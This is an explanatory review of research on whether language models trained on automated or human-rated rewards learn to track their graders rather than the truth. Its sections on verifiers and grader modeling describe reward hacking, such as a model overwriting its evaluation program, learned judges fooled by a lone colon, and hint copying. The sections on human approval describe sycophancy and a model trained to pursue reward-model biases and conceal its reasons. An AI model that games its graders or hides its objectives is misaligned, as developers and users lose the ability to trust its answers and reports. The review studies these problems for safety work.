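# Whether models trained on automated outcome rewards learn to model the grader instead of the world

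## Outcome rewards, graders and what a model could learn to track

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its attempts at a task and making attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Language models undergo it after learning to predict text from a very large body of writing. In mathematics and programming, the score usually depends only on the final number or the finished program. Such a score is an *outcome reward*, and whatever assigns it (a person, a program, another trained model) is the *grader*. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, the reward imitates human ratings. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, the grader is a *verifier*, an automated check that accepts or rejects each answer, and the reward is the result of that check. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) survey 58 studies of verifier errors. They trace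 RLVR's popularity to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and report that most open reasoning models now rely on RLVR.

Verifiers are inexpensive to run, need no human labels and seem hard to exploit. But they check something narrower than what their designers want, so some answers, called *accepted errors*, pass the check but fail the task. A model trained with a verifier could therefore learn to track either whether its answer is right or whether the verifier will accept it. The two coincide on most answers, so it is hard to find out which one a given model has learned.

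### Three kinds of automated grader

A *unit test* runs a piece of code on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected one. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) describes a function that ChatGPT wrote for a problem in HumanEval, a standard set of 164 programming tasks. The function should return the elements two lists have in common, sorted and without repeats. It builds the right list, but its return statement converts that list to a set, a data type that does not preserve order. The function passes every test supplied with the problem but fails on a pair of lists that each hold 6, 8 and 1. The researchers found the failure only because they had generated about 80 times as many tests as HumanEval supplies.

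The usual grader for a mathematics problem is a *reference-answer checker*, which extracts the final answer from the response, standardizes its format and compares it with a stored key. The checker has to accept different forms of the same number, such as 1/2 and 0.5, and this leniency can also let wrong answers through. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) audited four such checkers, one of which tolerates a difference of one part in ten thousand, so it accepts 10,001 when the correct answer is 10,000. When the correct answer was 10,000 or more, this checker accepted every off-by-one answer on which it returned a verdict, but it accepted none when the correct answer was smaller.

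The third kind, a *learned verifier*, is a language model that takes the question, the reference answer and the response, and returns yes or no. It can match "3 hours" with "180 minutes", which hand-written rules tend to miss. It can also accept responses that contain no answer. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) got learned verifiers to accept a lone colon as a correct answer. Two large open models accepted the bare words "Thought process:" between 60 and 90 percent of the time.

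Developers choose among these graders knowing some of their faults. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found in *From Accuracy to Robustness* that rule-based checkers for mathematics almost never accept a wrong answer but reject about 14 percent of right ones. DeepSeek-R1's developers kept learned reward models out of its reasoning training because, as they explain in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), such models are prone to *reward hacking*, in which the model being trained gets a high reward in a way its designers did not intend. Other developers combine several kinds of grader, as in *Cross-Domain Hybrid OPD for Generalizable Search Agents* (2026), which uses exact matching where the answer has one form, trained reward models where it has many, and test cases for code.

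### One step of training

RLVR commonly uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues at DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) calls it the "workhorse" for improving the reasoning of language models.

A step begins with the model writing a group of answers to one question. DeepSeek-R1's training used 16 per question and 32 questions per step. The grader scores each answer, say 1 for accepted and 0 for rejected. For each answer the algorithm then computes an *advantage*:

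*A* = (*r* − *m*) / *s*

Here *r* is the answer's own reward, *m* is the average reward in its group, and *s* is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Finally, the algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the words of answers with a positive advantage more likely and those of answers with a negative advantage less likely. Every word in an answer gets the same advantage, whether it belongs to the step that solved the problem or to a harmless mistake. To keep each update small, the algorithm caps the gain from changing a word's probability and can also penalize the model for drifting away from an earlier copy of itself.

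Suppose the verifier accepts 4 of 16 answers to a question. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each accepted answer has an advantage of about +1.73, even if it is wrong, and each rejected answer has an advantage of about −0.58. If the verifier accepts only one of 16 answers to a harder question, that answer's advantage is about +3.87. A wrong answer accepted on a problem the model cannot otherwise solve therefore gets more than twice the reinforcement it would get if four answers were accepted. If the verifier accepts all 16 answers, or none, every advantage is zero, as *NGRPO* (2025) points out, and the model learns nothing from that question.

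In some groups, every answer that passes is wrong. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained three small coding models with GRPO on basic Python problems, rewarding any program that passed the three or so tests supplied with each problem. Zhang then ran the programs through about a hundred more tests per problem. In 12 to 14 percent of the groups where at least one program had passed the original tests, every passing program failed the larger suite, so all the positive reinforcement went to programs that failed it. Some of the extra tests were faulty, however, and Zhang's audit confirmed 45 to 63 percent of such programs as wrong, depending on the model.

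Gupta and Joshi conclude that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in a formal model that verifier feedback alone cannot separate correct answers from wrong answers that the verifier accepts. What a language model learns to represent during this training is a separate question.

### Four claims about what the model has learned

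*World-modeling* means representing what is true, such as whether a program works, and using that representation to choose an answer. *Grader-modeling* means representing what the grader will accept and using that to choose an answer. The grader is part of the world, so knowing which tests a program must pass is also knowledge about the world. The distinction depends on which representation the model uses to choose its answer when the two disagree.

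People who worry about grader-modeling, and people who dismiss the worry, often run together four claims of rising strength:

1. The model's behavior fits the grader.
2. The model has an internal feature for "will be accepted".
3. That feature drives its answers.
4. The model pursues acceptance as a goal.

The easiest claim to establish is that a model's behavior fits the grader, but this is also the weakest evidence about what happens inside the model. Zhang's three small coding models were rewarded for some wrong programs throughout training, but the share of wrong programs among the rewarded ones did not grow over 400 steps in any of them. Among programs that passed the weak tests, 9 of the 11 most persistent kinds of error were at least as common in samples from the untrained models as in those from the trained ones. The models were most likely being rewarded for mistakes they would have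 made anyway. A model can do this without representing its tests, though Zhang's models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently over longer runs. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research, recalls an older example of behavior that fits the reward for the wrong reason. A game-playing agent rewarded for reaching a coin learned to run to the right instead, because the coin had always been at the right-hand end of the level.

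Testing the claim about an internal feature requires looking at activations, the long lists of numbers that a model computes at each layer as it processes text. A *feature* is a pattern in those numbers that stands for some property, and researchers usually look for one with a *probe*, a simple classifier that is typically linear. They record the activations for many answers, label each answer by the property (accepted or rejected, for example), and train the probe to predict the label from the activations. If the probe then sorts new answers correctly, the activations contain information about the property.

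It is less certain that the probe detects the property it is meant to detect. If acceptance and correctness agree on 95 percent of the answers, a probe that detects correctness perfectly will predict acceptance with 95 percent accuracy. Comparing probe scores before and after training doesn't settle the question either. Zhang points out that earlier researchers had decoded the correctness of code from models trained without reinforcement learning, and that a probe's readings can rise during training merely because the model more often produces an output it could already produce.

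A feature can also be present in the activations without affecting the model's answers. To test whether it does affect them, researchers use *steering*, which means adding the feature's direction to the activations while the model is writing, or removing it, and checking whether the behavior changes. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Wu and Tang on Phi-4-mini, a small model that had learned to overwrite the program evaluating its code and did so in 99.9 percent of attempts. Wu and Tang extracted a direction for "shortcut" from contrasting pairs of sentences. Suppressing it while the model was writing lowered the rate to 72.3 percent. The direction therefore probably contributes to the cheating, but most of the cheating continued without it, and a direction for "shortcut" is not quite the same as a direction for "the grader will accept this".

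The claim that the model pursues acceptance as a goal is stronger still. A feature that represents "these tests will pass" might influence answers only in coding exercises like those where training formed it. A model with acceptance as its goal would also pursue it in unfamiliar tasks, and would change its behavior if it learned that the grader rewarded something else. Højmark and colleagues call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that it represents its grader internally and acts on its beliefs about what will earn reward. Their definition covers models that pursue approval for its own sake and those that pursue it as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification.

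Reward hacking and reward-seeking can each occur without the other. The same group's shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), gives the example of a model that always adds a line telling the test software to skip a difficult test. This is reward hacking, but a narrow habit is enough to explain it. A reward-seeking model may behave impeccably if its grader is good.

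Theorists have disagreed for years about which of these to expect. Mallen and Shlegeris describe three views in their 2025 essay *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*. One is that powerful models will come to pursue reward intrinsically, another is that reward instead "chisels" a set of context-dependent patterns into them, and the third is that they may end up with an almost arbitrary long-term goal. All three predict the behavior that training rewards, so watching a model do well in training does little to settle the disagreement. A related post, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, says that people commonly fail to distinguish the observed hacking from the motive behind it.

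Researchers can look for a model's motives in its *chain of thought*, the reasoning text it writes before its answer. In DeepSeek-R1's first training run, a template required this text, but the reward scored only its format and the final answer, not the content of the reasoning. When a model writes that it will choose an answer because a checker will accept it, that is evidence no probe can supply. This evidence is patchy, however. Højmark and colleagues warn that a model can act on a belief about the grader without writing it down, and that what it does write often doesn't match what it then does.

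### Replacement or addition

If a model represents what its grader accepts, that representation may have replaced its knowledge of what is true, or the model may have both.

There is a fair argument that models learn to model the grader in addition to the world, rather than instead of it. When a verifier rarely errs, solving the problem is still the most common way to pass, so training keeps reinforcing whatever computations produce correct answers. The simplest way to predict such a verifier may be to work out the truth and remember a few exceptions. On this view, the model of the grader is a small addition to the model of the world and matters only when the verifier errs.

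The argument weakens as the grader gets worse. If a judge accepts a colon as an answer, a model can earn reward without doing any mathematics. Zhao and colleagues found this flaw when one of their training runs collapsed. The answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or pieces of words), mostly stock openings such as "Solution", and the judge kept rewarding them. Such training no longer reinforces the ability to solve problems. That ability may decay or remain in the network without affecting the output, and the output looks the same either way.

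Zhang's experiment is weak evidence against the worry that models learn to model the grader instead of the world. On problems outside the training set, models trained on the weak tests scored only 0.20 percentage points lower than models trained on the stronger ones. But these models showed no sign of having learned anything about their grader, so the result is little evidence of what happens to models that have.

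Whether a capable model tracks the truth or the grader matters most when people question it about something they can't check themselves. Suppose someone asks such a model whether the function that loses its sorting order works. If the feature that determines the reply is "accepted", the model will say yes, because the function passes its tests, and the questioner will mistake the grader's verdict for the model's belief. If a representation of the truth survives alongside that feature, a probe might still recover it. But if training has replaced that representation, better questioning won't help, and the questioner will need a source of information other than the model.

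## The earlier case of models trained on human approval

Before RLVR became common, researchers worried that models might learn to model human graders instead of the world. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center, describes this worry most clearly, through a thought experiment. Later researchers have tested parts of it on real models, with mixed results.

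### The human simulator and the direct translator

A hypothetical AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Its predictor takes the camera footage so far and a planned sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People approve the plans whose predicted footage looks good. Some plans look good only because they involve tampering with the camera or swapping the diamond for a fake. To predict the footage correctly, the predictor must also predict the tampering, so that information is somewhere in its computation, and the problem is how to extract it.

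An obvious approach is to add a second output, the reporter, which uses the predictor's computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People train it on their own answers for simple scenarios, where they can tell what happened, and hope that it will also answer truthfully about scenarios they can't follow.

Two different reporters would do perfectly on the simple scenarios. The *direct translator* puts the predictor's picture of the world into human terms. If the predictor tracks what occupies each point in space, the direct translator answers by looking up where the diamond is. The *human simulator* uses only the footage and the actions from that picture, and answers with what a person who saw them would conclude.

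The two reporters give the same answer whenever the person would be right, so they have the same training loss (the measure of error that training reduces) and the data can't favor either. They differ only when the person would be wrong. For example, if a plan puts a convincing fake on the pedestal, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe.

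Mistakes in the training answers make the problem worse. Suppose people get 20 of 1,000 training questions wrong. The human simulator matches all 1,000 answers and the direct translator only 980, so training favors the simulator. Christiano and colleagues note this but mostly set it aside, because they think the problem remains even when the answers are perfect.

The human simulator models its grader, who is a person. The predictor still represents the tampering, but this doesn't help someone who asks about the diamond.

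### Raters in a hurry

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) expected a model rewarded for seeming correct to become more convincing without becoming more accurate, and they tested this with real people.

In the reading task, a small model based on Llama 2 received a question about a long story, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The researchers tried two reward models, one that imitated people's judgments of such arguments and a general one based on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. In the programming task, another small model wrote Python solutions to algorithmic problems. A solution counted as correct if it passed all the tests supplied with the problem, an average of 34 per problem.

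Human raters then judged answers to 250 questions per task, without knowing whether an answer came from the model before or after training. The 35 raters for the reading task had three minutes per answer. The 10 programming students who rated code had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests.

| Task and training reward | Change in raters' approval | Share of raters' verdicts that were wrong | Share of wrong answers that raters accepted |
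|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three settings. The raters put slightly more effort into checking the trained model's programs, spending more time on them and writing more tests. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, the models' accuracy improved and their errors misled raters far less often.

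The programming experiment rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem, instead of using a reward model. The researchers had too few human ratings to train a reward model, and they had seen in a pilot study that raters mostly judged programs by writing two or three simple tests. This setup is RLVR with a weak verifier, which makes the programming result more relevant to automated graders than the paper's title suggests.

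After this training, the model's wrong programs could pass all three to five of a rater's tests, although the model had never seen them. Before training, its wrong programs typically failed the rater's first test. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8 percent of the full suite, while the earlier model's program passed 58.3 percent of the suite and often failed the rater's first test. Wen and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to predict raters' tests. A simpler explanation is that training favored programs that handle easy inputs, and such programs pass easy tests whoever writes them. The result shows that the model's behavior came to fit the grader, but not that the model represents the grader.

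The reading results look weaker now than they did in 2024. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it cut each story to a few hundred tokens. In 86 to 88 percent of cases, the remaining text did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models were given none of the story. When they reran the training with the general reward model, the trained model chose the same letter about 98 percent of the time and argued for it regardless.

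They then gave both models the full story, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had the model give its reasons before its answer. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training. When they went back to the shortened story, the newer model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose.

Wen's team replied that limited information was part of the design, since real raters don't have time to check long texts either. The critics repeated only one of the three settings and did not rerun the human study. In the programming task, they found that the experiment's code cut off about a third of the prompts and limited the length of programs, which may have encouraged dense code that raters find hard to read. They did not retrain that model.

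The critics' main finding limits what the reading experiment can show. If a model has not seen the relevant part of a story, it has no knowledge for a direct translator to report. If the reward model does not have the story, it can reward arguments only for sounding good. When both models had the story, being right was the better way to earn reward.

### Flattery before and after preference training

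*Sycophancy*, the tendency to affirm a user's beliefs even when they are wrong, is the best-known sign that models learn what raters like. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts the main evidence. Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy across RLHF-trained models, and found that raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched a user's beliefs. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too flattering.

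Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on ratings makes a model more sycophantic. In their idealized account, training changes the probability *p*(*y*) of an answer *y* to

*p*′(*y*) = *p*(*y*) · e^(*βr*(*y*)) / *Z*

Here *r*(*y*) is the answer's reward, *β* is the strength of the training, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose that before training, a model agrees with a user's false claim 30 percent of the time, the reward is 1 for agreeing and 0 for correcting the user, and *β* is 1. Training raises the rate to about 54 percent. If the rate had started at 1 percent, training would raise it to less than 3 percent.

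Under light training, sycophancy grows if the reward model gives higher scores, on average, for agreeing with users than for correcting them. Bias in the raters' comparisons can produce this gap. Shapira and colleagues found that such gaps were common in their experiments.

Preference training may still be a minor cause of the sycophancy that users see. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy at successive checkpoints of three small open models. Their benchmarks covered giving up a right answer when the user objects, siding with the user's opinions, and flattering people who ask for advice. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example responses, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92 percent of what they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by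 4.2 points on average.

One of the larger increases came during OLMo 3's final stage, RLVR, when its rate of siding with the user's opinions rose from 81.8 to 93.5 percent. Tülu 3 also finished with RLVR, but its rate rose by only 1.5 points, so this is weak evidence about verifiers in general. Raters' preferences may also have entered through the fine-tuning examples, because models that had gone through preference training wrote many of them.

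Flattery is therefore poor evidence that a model represents its own raters, since the model may have copied the habit. Yang and colleagues found directions in the models' activations that could change how much the models flattered, but these were directions for agreeing with the user, which is different from pleasing a grader.

### A model built to please its graders

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (March 2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained a model to do whatever it believed reward models rate highly. They then asked four teams who knew nothing of this to investigate the model, and three found the objective. According to a summary by the United Nations University, auditors used unusual activations to help link the model's behavior to particular training documents.

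Those documents described 52 supposed biases of reward models, which they attributed to a fictional Oxford study. One was a preference for chocolate in recipes, whether or not it belonged there. The researchers then trained the model to act on most of the biases and to keep quiet about its reasons. The model also began to act on the biases they had left out of this training, which suggests it had learned a general strategy and not just memorized habits.

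Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a feature inside the model that, in ordinary text, was active almost only in passages about the fictional study or its biases. When they gave the model 100 short prompts laid out as conversations between a human and an assistant, the feature was active in all of them. Without that layout, it was active in only one, a request for a poem, which is the subject of one of the biases.

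They also suppressed this feature and several related ones. The model had picked up the habit of following a poem with a rhyme about writing it, although no one had trained it to. Suppression cut the probability of that rhyme from about 48 to 12 percent. Before suppression, the model followed a list of law schools by urging the user to call 911 in 42 percent of samples and to vote in 56 percent. Those rates fell to 6 percent and zero.

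Chocolate was different, because the model had been trained to recommend it. When asked for the best soup ingredient, it answered "chocolate" mainly because of cooking features unrelated to reward models. The model had learned to recommend chocolate directly, alongside the general strategy. The strategy still had some influence, since pushing the bias features below zero changed the answer to "vegetables".

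In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model on Llama 3.3 70B. The model exploited the biases left out of training when it was trained on pairs of better and worse answers, but not when it only imitated high-scoring answers. The researchers found a feature that was active both on the words where the model exploited a bias and on the documents describing the biases. In the original Llama model, the feature responds mainly to chemistry and other technical text, so its meaning is less clear.

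At first, the rebuilt model would explain its odd remarks by pointing to flaws in its reward models. After it was trained to hide its secret, it almost never gave this explanation, even when the questioner already knew the secret.

These studies show that a model can represent its graders' preferences, use that representation to choose its answers, and extend it to preferences that training never rewarded. They don't show how often ordinary training produces such a model, because the researchers gave the model a written description of the graders and then rewarded it for using that description. They also don't show whether the model keeps its knowledge of what is true, because giving a bad recommendation, such as chocolate soup, doesn't require it to contradict anything it represents as true.

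Detection methods that work on purpose-built models may fail on others. Wen and colleagues tried a kind of probe that had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code. On their own coding model it did little better than chance, perhaps because that model had no internal representation that its programs were wrong. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly in *Position* that many studies of human-like misalignment need stronger evidence before they can support critical safety decisions.

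### Human raters and automated graders

An automated grader is in some respects easier to model than a person. Human raters disagree with one another, and in Wen's programming task the correlation between their verdicts was only 0.63. A fixed test suite normally gives the same program the same verdict every time, so a model that finds a gap in the tests can keep exploiting it for reward.

The grader can also be much simpler than the task. A human simulator has to reproduce a person's reasoning, which takes a lot of work, though the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* considers cases where it would still be much simpler and faster than the direct translator. Passing three known tests can take far less work than finding a general solution to a hard problem. If the model can open the file containing the tests, it doesn't need to have learned about them beforehand.

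Before anyone rates its answers, a model has already been trained on plenty of text about human weaknesses, including flattery, false confidence and invented statistics. But that text doesn't list the inputs that a private test suite will use to check a particular program. The model has to discover them by trial, and it may learn only whether the program passed from each attempt.

A gap that a model finds in one problem's tests may not help it with the next problem, whose tests have different gaps. The model can still learn regularities that hold across problems, such as that tests tend to use small, ordinary inputs. A reference-answer checker with a fixed tolerance is easier to exploit, because it has the same flaw on every problem. Learned verifiers are more like human raters, since they were trained on much of the same text as the models they grade, though some accept empty answers, which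 human raters are less likely to do.

Automated graders also supply the correct labels that Christiano and colleagues wanted for cases where a person would be wrong. If an answer key is right about a problem on which a hurried rater would accept a persuasive error, a model gains reward by solving the problem and loses it by imitating the rater.

After training, a model that has learned what raters like can use that knowledge in almost any conversation, because users resemble raters. But few users run hidden tests, so a model could represent what a test suite accepts without this showing in ordinary conversations.

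## Why the reward cannot separate correct answers from accepted errors

Suppose a model in training writes eight programs for one problem, and four of them, A, B, C and D, pass the tests. A, B and C are correct. D is an accepted error, like the ChatGPT function that finds the right elements and then loses their order. The average reward is 0.5 and so is the standard deviation, so a GRPO step gives each passing program an advantage of +1 and each failing program −1. The step therefore reinforces D as much as it reinforces A, B or C.

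If D were correct and A were the error, the rewards would be the same, and so would the advantages and the change to the model's weights. They would also be the same if all four programs were correct. Moya and colleagues build their analysis on this fact. They work out when training raises the reward while making the model worse at its task, and they prove that the verifier's verdicts alone can't guarantee a remedy. The identical rewards don't by themselves show that a model trained this way must learn to represent acceptance instead of correctness.

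### When the share of errors grows

The *acceptance probability*, *p*, is the chance that the verifier accepts the model's answer. The *hacked share*, *q*, is the fraction of accepted answers that are wrong. Among the eight programs, *p* is 0.5 and *q* is 0.25. Moya and colleagues assume that the verifier never rejects a correct answer, so the chance of a correct answer is *p*(1 − *q*), or 0.375.

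The average reward equals *p*, whatever the value of *q*. Suppose more training raises *p* to 0.8. If *q* rises to 0.4, the chance of a correct answer still improves, to 0.48. If *q* rises to 0.6, that chance falls to 0.32, although the reward has risen by the same amount. The chance of a correct answer falls whenever *q* rises enough to outweigh the gain from a higher *p*.

To find out when the hacked share grows, the researchers treat training as *gradient flow*, an idealization in which the weights move continuously in the direction that raises acceptance fastest. The hacked share then grows exactly when

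*q* ‖*h* − *g*‖² + (*h* − *g*) · (*g* − *n*) > 0

Here *g* is the direction of weight change that increases the probability of correct answers fastest (formally, the gradient of their log-probability). The vectors *h* and *n* are the corresponding gradients for accepted errors and rejected answers.

The first term, the *hack bias*, is never negative. In each update, it pushes the model toward accepted errors in proportion to their share of the accepted answers. The second term, the *correctness-to-hack leakage*, is positive when the change that favors correct answers over rejected ones also favors accepted errors over correct answers. For example, if correct programs differ from rejected ones mainly in handling small, ordinary inputs, training the model to handle such inputs could help programs that handle nothing else more than it helps correct ones. Leakage can also be negative, and if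 it is negative enough, the hacked share shrinks.

Moya and colleagues checked this in a small artificial task with eight prompts and 48 possible answers to each. In three versions of the task, the acceptance rate started at two-thirds and the hacked share at 30 percent. The versions differed only in the features of the rejected answers.

| Hack bias at the start | Leakage at the start | Sum | Correctness as acceptance rose |
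|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | +1 | 2.2 | Rose briefly, then fell |
| 1.2 | −1 | 0.2 | Rose, then fell |
| 1.2 | −3 | −1.8 | Rose throughout |

The result also depended on what share of accepted answers were wrong at the start. With leakage of −1, correctness rose throughout when that share was 10 percent and fell throughout when it was 50 percent.

So an imperfect verifier doesn't always make a model produce more and more errors. Errors have grown in some experiments on language models but not in others, and *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) offers an explanation. It starts from the idealized training formula used in the sycophancy study, in which an answer's probability grows by a factor that depends only on its reward. All accepted answers to a question then become more likely by the same factor, so the trained model inherits the proportion of them that are wrong. If one accepted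 answer in four was wrong before training, one in four is wrong afterwards.

Real training departs from the formula because the model uses the same weights for every question. Li and colleagues studied this with a tiny network that multiplied single digits. For each of 64 questions, the verifier accepted the correct product and one wrong number. Before training, about 13 percent of the network's accepted answers were wrong. When every question had its own wrong number, training cut that share to 2.5 percent. When all 64 questions shared the same wrong number, the share after training averaged 16 percent, though the ten runs ranged from 2 to 56 percent. Tripling the learning rate (the size of each training step) made the shared error grow in all ten runs, by about 60 percentage points on average.

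When the verifier rejects a number on one question, training makes the network less likely to give that number on every question, and when the verifier accepts it, training makes the network more likely to give it. For an error that passes on only one question, the rejections outweigh the acceptance, but an error that passes on most questions can be reinforced overall. The effect disappeared in an experiment that gave each question its own parameters. Because the effect depends on how many questions an answer passes on and not on whether it is right, it gives no general protection against errors. It does suggest that the grader flaws that matter most are those that recur across many problems.

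### What the training record leaves open

Moya and colleagues prove three limits on what a developer can do with the records of a training run when looking for errors that the verifier accepted. They assume the records contain every prompt, answer and verdict, the model's weights at every step, and anything that can be computed from these.

No one can tell from the training record alone whether the verifier accepted any wrong answers. Imagine two worlds with the same verifier. In one, everything the verifier accepts is correct, and in the other, some of it is wrong. If the same model starts training in both worlds with the same random choices, it writes the same first answers, the verifier returns the same verdicts, and the algorithm makes the same update. The same is true of every later step, so the two records are identical. Any check that uses only the record therefore gives the same result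 in both worlds. If it reports errors, it is wrong about the first world, and if it reports none, it misses the errors in the second.

Knowing that some accepted answers are wrong doesn't reveal which ones. If a world has both correct answers and accepted errors, we can construct a second world by swapping the two groups, so that every accepted answer that was right becomes wrong and the reverse. The records again match, so a method that relies on them must label program D "wrong" with the same probability in both worlds. That label is correct in one world and mistaken in the other, so in at least one of them the method errs about D with a probability of at least one half.

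The same swap means that no correction based only on the record is guaranteed to make accepted errors less likely without also making correct answers less likely. The accepted errors of one world are the correct answers of the other, and the correction is the same in both, so if it suppresses errors in one, it suppresses correct answers in the other. This includes the common practice of penalizing the model for drifting from an earlier copy of itself. The penalty limits how far the model moves, but the verifier still determines the direction.

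These limits apply to guarantees that must hold whatever the correct answers are. Someone who knows what the task requires can rule out most of the alternatives. For example, anyone who knows that a Python set has no fixed order can read program D and see that it is wrong. Moya and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs no longer apply once such knowledge rules out the swapped world. The proofs show that this knowledge has to come from somewhere other than the verifier.

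### A language model that learned to copy the hint

The researchers also tested their analysis on Qwen2-0.5B, a small open language model. Each prompt gave a rule for replacing digits, such as "1 becomes 12 and 2 becomes 21", and six digits to replace. Under that rule, 122112 becomes 122121121221. An answer was correct only if all 12 digits were right, but the verifier checked only the last two. The prompt also contained a hint with the right last two digits and at least one mistake before them, so copying the hint always produced a wrong answer that passed.

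The model first learned from examples of correct answers, copied hints and rejected answers, then trained with GRPO for 20 rounds on 320 answers in total. In one setting, acceptance on test prompts rose from 69.5 to 99.4 percent, while correctness fell from 30.5 to 2.2 percent. The share of accepted answers that were wrong rose from 56.2 to 97.8 percent. Acceptance rose and correctness fell in all five runs, which started from the same model with different random seeds. A second setting, with a different mixture of examples, gave similar results.

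The digit experiment is a very clear case of reward hacking, but it was set up to produce one. Every prompt contained the shortcut, the model had been taught to use it, and more than half of the accepted answers were already wrong when reinforcement learning began. Zhang's coding models, whose tests had a different gap for each problem, showed no such growth over 400 steps. The digit experiment shows that the collapse can happen quickly, but it is little evidence of how often it happens in ordinary training.

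The researchers fixed this by adding information about correctness. In an *audit*, they looked up whether an accepted answer was really correct. They used the errors they found to estimate which change in the weights would make accepted errors more likely, then moved the weights the opposite way. They also adjusted this correction to keep the total acceptance rate the same, as nearly as they could estimate. If the acceptance rate stays the same and accepted errors become rarer, correct answers must become more common.

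When every accepted answer was audited, the model finished at 97.2 percent correctness instead of 2.2 percent. When a random quarter were audited, about 72 labels per run, it still reached 95.2 percent. More verdicts from the same verifier could not guarantee this improvement, however many were collected. The adjustment for acceptance made the model improve sooner but wasn't essential. Without it, the correction finished at 98.4 percent with full auditing and 96.1 percent with a quarter. The audits in this experiment were never wrong, though, and labels for real programs or proofs are harder to get and less reliable.

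### From rewarding acceptance to representing it

The reward depends only on whether the grader accepts the answer, and training makes the model better at getting reward. The argument for grader-modeling concludes from this that the model learns to represent what the grader will accept, but that conclusion needs an assumption about what happens inside the model.

A reward scores an answer, and many different computations can produce the same answer. Consider three models that all write program D. One wrongly believes that a Python set keeps its order. Another has worked out that the tests never check the order. A third has no belief about either and reproduces a pattern common in published code. All three receive the same advantage of +1, and training strengthens whatever led each of them to D. Only in the second model does this strengthen a representation of the grader. In the first, it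 reinforces a false belief about Python, which makes the model's knowledge of the world worse. The Qwen model is probably closest to the third. Its behavior fits a verifier that checks two digits, but a habit of copying hints would produce all of its accepted errors.

The reward is also the same for a model that optimizes for correctness and one that optimizes for acceptance, as long as they write the same answers. This counts against the argument, because which of the two a model learns from those answers must then depend on something else, such as which computations it starts with and which are easiest to strengthen.

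A model may well have a concept of correctness before reinforcement learning begins. Learning which code works helps it predict the millions of programs, bug reports and corrections in its training text. This would explain why researchers could decode the correctness of code from models without reinforcement learning. Such a model already encodes the kind of information that rules out the swapped worlds in the proofs, so reinforcement learning only has to preserve the distinction between right and wrong.

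Mallen and Shlegeris, in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, likewise expect pretraining to have a lasting influence. They suggest that many current models probably finish reinforcement learning without some kinds of reward hacking that would have earned reward, because the models never happened to try them. A toy model from the research group Geodesic similarly illustrates that what a model learns can depend heavily on which strategies it tries first.

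None of this shows that the model uses its concept of correctness to choose its answers, since a model can represent a program as wrong and still submit it. But having this concept makes it less likely that the model represents only whether an answer will be accepted.

### Turner's argument that reward is not the target

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Alex Turner, 2022) makes the best-known case against expecting trained systems to aim at their reward. The essay concerns policy-gradient methods, the family of algorithms that includes GRPO. It is the source of the view that reward "chisels" patterns of thought into a system.

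Turner imagines people training a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. As it does so, its network is processing trash, cans and arm movements, so the reward strengthens those computations. The robot may later discover that the button causes the reward, but it has never been rewarded for thinking about the button, and its decisions still come from computations about trash. If the robot pressed the button, it would only retrain itself to press buttons, which would not put away any trash. On this account, reward happens to a system during training, and the system need not want it or even have a concept of it.

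Turner argues that training selects for anything that goes along with reward just as strongly as it selects for getting reward. If a system gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects equally for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects. So the fact that training selects for systems that get a lot of reward doesn't show that those systems pursue reward. Evolution likewise selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that pursue it.

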